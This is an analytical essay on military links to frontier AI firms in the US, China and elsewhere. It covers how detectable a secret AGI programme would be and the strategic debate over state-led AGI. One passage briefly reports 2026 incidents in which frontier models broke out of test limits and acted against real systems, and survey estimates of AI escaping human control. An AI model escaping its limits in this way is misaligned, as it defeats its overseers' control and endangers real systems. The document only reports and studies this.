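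Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models to train defence systems. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that they had trained Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This technique, called distillation, requires only the ability to question the stronger model and record its answers, so the companies did not have to agree to it. The 2020 survey did not count a military student's use of a published method as a tie for its inventor. By the same reasoning, neither company would get a "yes" for this.

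*Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. It is less confident that the PLA has bought generative AI for this purpose, calling that "likely". This difference in confidence seems right, because researchers publish papers about the models they adapt, whereas a purchase may leave only a notice that a unit later cancels.

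### The case against DeepSeek

American officials go further and say that DeepSeek itself assists the PLA. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports a June 2025 Reuters interview in which an unnamed State Department official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that this went beyond letting them download its models, that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutes, and that procurement records of the PLA and related organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times.

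Only the claim about services would show that the developer itself helped, because the 150 mentions could all come from contractors who used the public models. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official offered no documents about the services. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not reply to a request for comment. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, disputed a related claim that DeepSeek had large numbers of restricted H100 chips, and said DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800 chips instead.

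A committee of American agencies evidently took the allegations seriously enough to approve adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025. American firms need a licence to sell to companies on this trade blacklist. A year later the government had still not added DeepSeek, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times. More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be added, because the Trump administration wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that officials had cleared it. The committee's decision is some evidence against the company, though outsiders do not know what the committee saw.

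According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in January 2026 that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. In the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026), Moolenaar concedes that there was no public indication at the time of Nvidia's help that DeepSeek was a military contractor. As later evidence, he cites the Jamestown study by Cheung and Lau. That study found that other firms had won contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, which does not confirm that DeepSeek itself works for the military. Because the letter cites the study, the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

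The Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies in October 2026 because of the risk of sending American data to China, not because of any work for the PLA. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Washington had "overstretched" the idea of national security, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*.

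### Zhipu

The US Commerce Department put another developer, Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu, a Beijing company that trains large language models, says that the ban has no factual basis, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, which relays a CNN report of 4 December 2026. As with the Pentagon's list, the listing is an accusation, not proof, that a developer is helping the military.

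According to World Journal, a House investigation published in November 2026 found that people linked to a Chinese military hacking unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. Repeated visits are evidence of contact and would be enough for a "yes" under the surveys' rule. But the visitors might have come to buy software, inspect the company or plan joint work, and only some of these would amount to helping the military. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes less than a page of its public text to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, though its classified annex may contain more.

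World Journal also reports that the FBI named Zhipu's model as one of several that work with Artex, a hacking tool. American officials suspect that someone used Artex to break into an unclassified network used by the CIA. This is weak evidence of a link between Zhipu and the PLA, because hackers can use a model without its maker's knowledge, as they have often done with American models.

The House report has more information on a third kind of tie, between the state and the developers. One of its main findings is that China uses state policy and capital to promote freely downloadable models so that other countries will depend on them. If so, the government is supporting companies that build general-purpose AI, some of which have said they want AGI. However, the committee describes the motive as commercial and diplomatic influence, and a government can support an industry for those reasons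 without planning to build AGI for its army.

### Israel, France, Britain and Russia

Elsewhere, the best evidence is of armed forces buying or using commercial models. The Israeli military's own targeting systems are separate from these models. Probasco and colleagues mention two of them, Lavender and Gospel, which help officers choose targets, alongside Ukraine's Delta and the Pentagon's Maven. All four are decision aids for particular military tasks rather than general AI. But the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had also greatly increased its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, but an army can use a company's models through a cloud provider without one. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry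 after reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military access to models, software and services from Mistral, the country's leading AI company. The agreement is a purchase with some adaptation, and looks much like the American ones. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is weaker evidence of military involvement. It lists defence and security among the areas where the government might use AI, but the technology ministry signed it, and it does not commit the armed forces to buy anything.

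An army can use an openly released AI model without the developer's cooperation. Russia's forces, for example, could download Llama or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek's as easily as anyone else, and their use of it would not be evidence of Meta's or DeepSeek's intentions.

### How unequal the record is

The US military may have closer ties to frontier AI than any other military, or it may only appear to because the United States is by far the easiest country to study. The public can see the sum that the Pentagon committed to OpenAI, the law that created the AGI committee and, because of a lawsuit, emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior defence official. No comparable document about DeepSeek and the PLA is public.

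Chinese procurement notices are the nearest substitute, but they have large gaps. They exclude classified work, and McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of award notices from the first four months of 2023. The PLA seems to publish requests partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so the requests probably under-represent what it buys from established suppliers. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The researchers kept copies, but because the material is sensitive, they did not cite individual notices and invited readers with questions to contact them. Other scholars therefore cannot easily check their quotations or count the notices differently.

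How companies release their models also affects what outsiders can see. Using OpenAI's best models normally requires becoming a customer of OpenAI or one of its partners, so military use tends to produce a contract. A PLA laboratory can download a DeepSeek model without leaving a record. Even if the two militaries used language models equally, the American military would appear to have closer ties to developers.

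Research in English misses documents in Chinese and Russian, and it probably also overlooks military ties in countries that attract less attention, such as South Korea or Turkey. US congressional committees, think tanks and security firms actively search for links between Chinese companies and the PLA, while American companies mostly announce their own military agreements. The evidence on China therefore contains more accusations than the evidence on the United States, which relies more on press releases.

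Comparing sums of money across the two countries would be especially misleading, because the total for the Chinese award notices covers only published contracts with a stated price, while the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomy and AI includes drones and ships.

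## What does the record say about states' interest in general AI?

Armed forces clearly want general-purpose AI, and the United States has begun to plan for AGI. Public evidence also suggests that it is unlikely any military is running its own AGI programme on the scale of the leading companies. That evidence is much less reliable on secret work inside those companies and on why governments want the technology.

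### How much silence proves

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI "for major strategic purposes". The qualification matters because a Singaporean defence laboratory had been doing its own AGI research only three years earlier. They added that some military might be pursuing AGI anyway, since a government that wanted to use it to dominate others could classify the work. They still inferred from the lack of large government projects that governments might matter mainly as regulators of AGI companies rather than as drivers of the research.

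The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a programme if one existed. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret AGI programme, and that searches of public sources would reveal half of all such programmes. Out of 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a programme. The searches would reveal 50 of these and find nothing in the other 950 countries, 50 of which would also have a programme. An analyst who finds nothing should therefore lower the estimate from 10% to 50/950, or about 5%.

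The same calculation in symbols is:

P(programme | nothing found) = (1 − d) × p / [(1 − d) × p + (1 − p)]

Here p is the starting probability and d is the share of programmes that searches would reveal. If searches would reveal a tenth of them, finding nothing lowers a starting probability of 10% only to 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 9%.

| Share of programmes that searches would reveal | Chance after finding nothing, from 10% | Chance after finding nothing, from 50% |
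|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% |

Two people can reasonably disagree about whether a secret programme exists, even when both know that a search found no evidence of one. Someone who initially put the chance at 50% would still put it at 33% if the search had a 50% chance of detecting such a programme.

A second search helps only if it can find programmes that the first one missed. Two independent searches that each reveal half of all programmes would bring the 10% down to less than 3%. But the surveys of 2017 and 2020 both relied on papers, websites and press articles, so a programme missed by the first would probably have been missed by the second. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, because that would require knowing how many programmes remain undetected. The best one can do is consider what evidence a programme would leave.

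### What would give a secret programme away?

If AGI comes from the methods companies use now, a military that wanted to keep up with them would need an enormous data centre. In November 2026, the largest by power capacity was Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The site's computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the whole city of San Diego.

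Data centers like this are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts tell them apart from warehouses and factories in satellite images. They have cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and usually an electrical substation nearby. Permits for the diesel generators often provide the remaining information. An army could probably keep its permits out of public databases, but it could not easily hide the cooling equipment.

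Smaller data centres are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small one must be for outsiders to miss it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Satellites reliably detect sites with at least 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) unless someone is hiding them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

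The 10,000 figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can presumably identify data centres more reliably.

Electricity use may not reveal a military AI site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A navy could therefore run a fairly large site without connecting it to the grid.

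The largest site that a military could plausibly hide would have about as much computing power as the world's most powerful data centre had in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of 2024, while xAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a hidden site that could not grow would quickly fall behind.

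A military could make up some of the difference with better algorithms, or by starting from a model somebody else had trained. It could also spread the training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues think in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that this technique is making physical searches harder, but they expect a very scattered network to need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

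Spending on the largest computing sites is harder to hide than spending on smaller ones. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment, with its buildings and power supply, costs about $38 billion. A copy of New Carlisle would therefore cost about $39 billion, which would be hard to hide even in the American defence budget. A 130-megawatt site would cost about $5 billion, well under 1% of annual US defence spending, and Congress already funds some programmes through classified annexes.

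The staff may be the weakest point in any attempt at secrecy. The Manhattan Project is the usual evidence that a government can hide something huge, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recalls that Los Alamos appeared on no maps and that families arrived there under code names. But the secret was kept much better from Americans than from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the laboratory. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also inferred that there was an American bomb project from the fact that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If fifty well-known AI researchers left their jobs and went quiet, their colleagues would notice. (Silence in the journals is less telling now, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves.)

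AI researchers also have an unusual motive to speak up. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that those working on a secret project may fear what they are building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers, along with the spying and interception that states have used to look for secret weapons programmes.

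Events in 2026 lend this some support. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists called for the industry to slow down, and that an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the same concern. A military, though, would try to recruit people less likely to speak out, and would threaten them with prison if they did.

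All of these methods work less well on China. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites and covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (the plausible range is 30% to 79%). Koopmanschap and Barten cite another Epoch AI count, which found about 1.1 million chips in China that could not be matched to a company, more than enough for a hidden site of 100,000 chips. But American intelligence agencies see far more than the public does, and American officials have been quick to accuse Chinese companies of helping the PLA. They do not seem to have publicly accused the PLA of running its own frontier-scale programme, which is modest evidence that they have not found one.

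### What searches missed in 2020 and still miss

In 2020 a search for a secret AGI programme was much less likely to succeed than it would be now, mainly because nobody knew how large such a programme would be. Many projects in the survey consisted of a few people with ordinary computers, and a secret version would have fitted into an office. Even a military copy of OpenAI would have been small by present standards. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in May 2020 had 10,000 graphics chips and probably drew about 5 megawatts, which would make it too small for satellites to detect reliably. There was also no public database of AI data centres. Epoch AI did not launch its own until November 2025.

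The detection rate in 2020 was therefore probably closer to a tenth than to a half. Fitzgerald and colleagues were right that the public record showed no strategic pursuit of AGI, but this gave a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

Today's searches are much better at finding a separate military data centre, but they would easily miss classified work inside a company. If a government paid xAI to set aside 5% of Colossus 2 for a secret project, the project would have 70,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images would look the same. The researchers would not have to change employers, and the money could pass through a classified cloud contract. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses the chips inside, because companies often keep those arrangements secret.

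*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online forum post, considers whether an AI company could hide a period in which its systems were rapidly improving themselves. It lists several obstacles, including that the company might be unable to train a better model unless customers use its newest one, and that foreign spies would probably find out. The risk of leaks also grows with the number of people who know. A team of thirty could perhaps keep a government project quiet for a year or two, but a project that took over most of a company's research would be very hard to conceal.

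The lack of evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that any military has a separate programme at the frontier, especially in the United States, but it does little to rule out that a company is doing some classified research on general AI for a government.

### Customers, drivers or worried rivals?

A government that expects companies to build AGI has little reason to start a project of its own, so the absence of a programme does not show a lack of interest. Armed forces have made deals with AI companies since 2020, and they may simply be buying a useful technology, they may be starting to drive AGI research, or they may mainly fear that a rival will get AGI first.

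| Motive | What one would expect to see | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Contracts for finished models, with spending that follows price and usefulness | Plenty, including mass subscriptions and small contracts for adaptation |
| Driving AGI research | Payment for training runs, promises to buy models that do not exist yet, military goals in general training | No clear example |
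| Fear of a rival | Intelligence on foreign laboratories, protection against theft, plans for a surprise | Official speeches, section 1535 and other planning measures |

Most of the contracts look like ordinary purchases. In September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described using AI to speed up defence contracting and improve intelligence and logistics. MeriTalk also quotes him as wanting to "harness" the commercial dominance of American companies for military use. The companies had already become dominant by selling to civilians.

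Customers can still change the course of a technology if they buy enough of it. In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits produced, and its missile and space programmes helped to make the chips cheap and reliable. Judging by published contracts, AI companies depend far less on the Pentagon. If defence provided a third of a leading company's revenue, the company's research would probably shift towards military needs, even if no contract mentioned AGI.

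Only evidence about models that do not exist yet could show that militaries already drive the research. Such evidence could be a contract that paid for part of a training run, or a commitment to buy a future system, which Congress left out of section 1535. No such contract or commitment is public, though a classified contract might exist.

Fear of a rival is easiest to find in politicians' statements. In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction. Sanger and Volz report that he said he did not, but worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win at AI. He thought the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". About two weeks later, Stanley similarly said that the American technology sector was ahead and had to stay there.

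Speeches are weak evidence of motive, because officials can also cite a foreign threat to win funding or resist regulation. Governments' responses to a change in the threat would be more informative. Suppose China slowed its AI development and let inspectors confirm it. The Pentagon would keep paying for a chatbot that drafts maintenance reports, because it would still need the reports. If fear of China were the main reason for buying the most advanced systems as fast as possible, that buying should slow. If American officials wanted AGI for military dominance, they might speed up, because they would have a better chance of achieving that dominance.

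Even this test could mislead. The United States began the original Manhattan Project largely out of fear of a German bomb, but continued it after learning in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the project had staff, factories and other uses. Outsiders who looked only at 1945 would have concluded that fear of Germany had never been the reason for the project.

For now, ordinary demand explains most of the contracts, and fear of China explains much of the planning and nearly all of the rhetoric. The idea that militaries are driving AGI research has the least public evidence behind it, but secrecy would also hide evidence for it more than for the other explanations. These motives can coexist within a single defence ministry, where the officials who buy software for clerks may have no contact with those who worry about Chinese AGI.

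### Two surveys of opinion

Researchers have occasionally asked people in the field about these matters. The earliest survey to mention the military took place at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, where Baum (who later carried out the 2017 survey of projects) and colleagues questioned 21 attendees, most of them active AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the results.

The researchers asked each participant to suppose that the US military had built the first AGI able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation. Participants then estimated the probability that the outcome would be strongly negative for humanity. The researchers repeated the question for an open-source project and a for-profit company. Participants disagreed about how dangerous each developer would be. The survey covered only 21 people, all interested enough in AGI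 to attend a conference about it, so it could not settle how dangerous each developer would be. It does show that the early AGI community had no common view of military development.

The researchers also asked how $100 billion of extra funding would change the participants' forecasts, and the dates moved by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some participants read $1 billion instead.) Many AGI researchers in 2009 evidently thought they lacked ideas more than money. A single large data centre now costs tens of billions of dollars, so a state's money might matter more than they expected.

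The more recent survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covers people much closer to government. It collected answers from 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these specialists, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior officials, and nearly half of those with government experience had served in the Pentagon.

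The median respondent expected AGI-like systems, which the survey defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

A spread that wide suggests that people understood the question differently. Some may have imagined a permanent takeover, and others a program that briefly escapes from a test. Brief escapes have already happened. In July and August 2026, companies and the British government disclosed incidents in which several frontier models broke out of their limits in tests and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that these incidents all came after the survey closed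 and would surely have influenced the answers had they happened earlier.

Respondents gave less alarming answers to questions with a clearer meaning. Twenty-six percent gave at least a 10% chance that before 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people. Among the 56 who gave figures for both that risk and the highest risk society should accept, 61% put the actual risk at or above their limit.

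The researchers asked respondents which of four combinations of generality and autonomy in AI they would prioritize, a question especially relevant to the motives of the national security establishment. Only 10% chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what most people mean by military AGI. General systems with low autonomy and narrow systems with high autonomy each got 28%. In open-ended answers, several respondents preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" that would deepen the government's dependence on a few firms.

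These figures do not show what American officials in general think. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, found respondents through its professional contacts and people they suggested, and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Its funder, the Future of Life Institute, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it. Still, if the Pentagon's specialists were eager to build highly autonomous general AI, this group would probably have shown more enthusiasm for it.

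### Should a state try to build AGI first?

Many supporters of a state-led project argue that companies cannot protect AGI. They say a firm may keep out ordinary thieves but not a foreign intelligence service, while a government can guard buildings, vet staff and prosecute leakers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes what an American project would involve, with long sections on data-centre security, suppliers, personnel, funding, ownership and the chain of command.

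Voters might also reasonably want an elected government, rather than a chief executive, to control a system that could give its owner decisive power over everyone else. But a secret military project would hardly satisfy them, because neither they nor most of their representatives could see what it was doing. A more practical argument for government control is that a single project with a long lead could stop to fix safety problems, which a company with four close competitors may feel unable to do.

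The rival's response could erase that lead. If Washington announced an AGI project, Beijing would probably start or enlarge its own, and each would then have a reason to skip tests that might delay it by a month. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018), a paper from a strategy meeting of AI safety researchers, warned that a race could lead developers to cut corners in this way. It also raised the question of whether states could compete over security, predictability and control instead. Scher and colleagues go further and call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose", because they think the winner could not control what it had built.

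Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival that seems about to dominate the world through AI. The state might begin with covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the rival's data centres as a last resort. If every major power knows this, none can safely try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because rivals would see it coming and try to stop it.

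The comparison with nuclear weapons is shaky because a missile launch is unmistakable, while dangerous AI training is hard to detect from outside. Satellite images can show how many cooling units the New Carlisle data centre has, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous system. A state might therefore start a war over a harmless system, or wait for proof until it was too late to act. The threat of attack would also encourage governments to scatter and hide their data centres, which would make everyone's estimates less accurate. A paper from OpenAI on AI and international security likewise tries to identify levels of capability that could upset deterrence. It also notes that the nuclear order took decades to build and that the world survived them partly by luck.

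In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, argue against planning for only one danger. They write that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, act on its own, or destabilise relations between states. A policy that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to get the decisive weapon first would probably make a crisis with China more likely.

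On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, replied on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". His opponents had not quite asked for unilateral disarmament. Sanger and Volz describe Amodei's proposal as a global slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill to pause advanced AI, had urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an agreement.

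Stanley's objection is stronger against an agreement that nobody can check, because a country that kept its word might be disarming alone. Scher and colleagues accept that states would fear cheating unless they had a credible way to detect it. How much a country could gain by cheating depends on the terms. If both countries only stopped building larger data centres, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would change little, because the biggest known sites are more than ten times as powerful, but if they shut those sites down, the hidden one could put its owner ahead.
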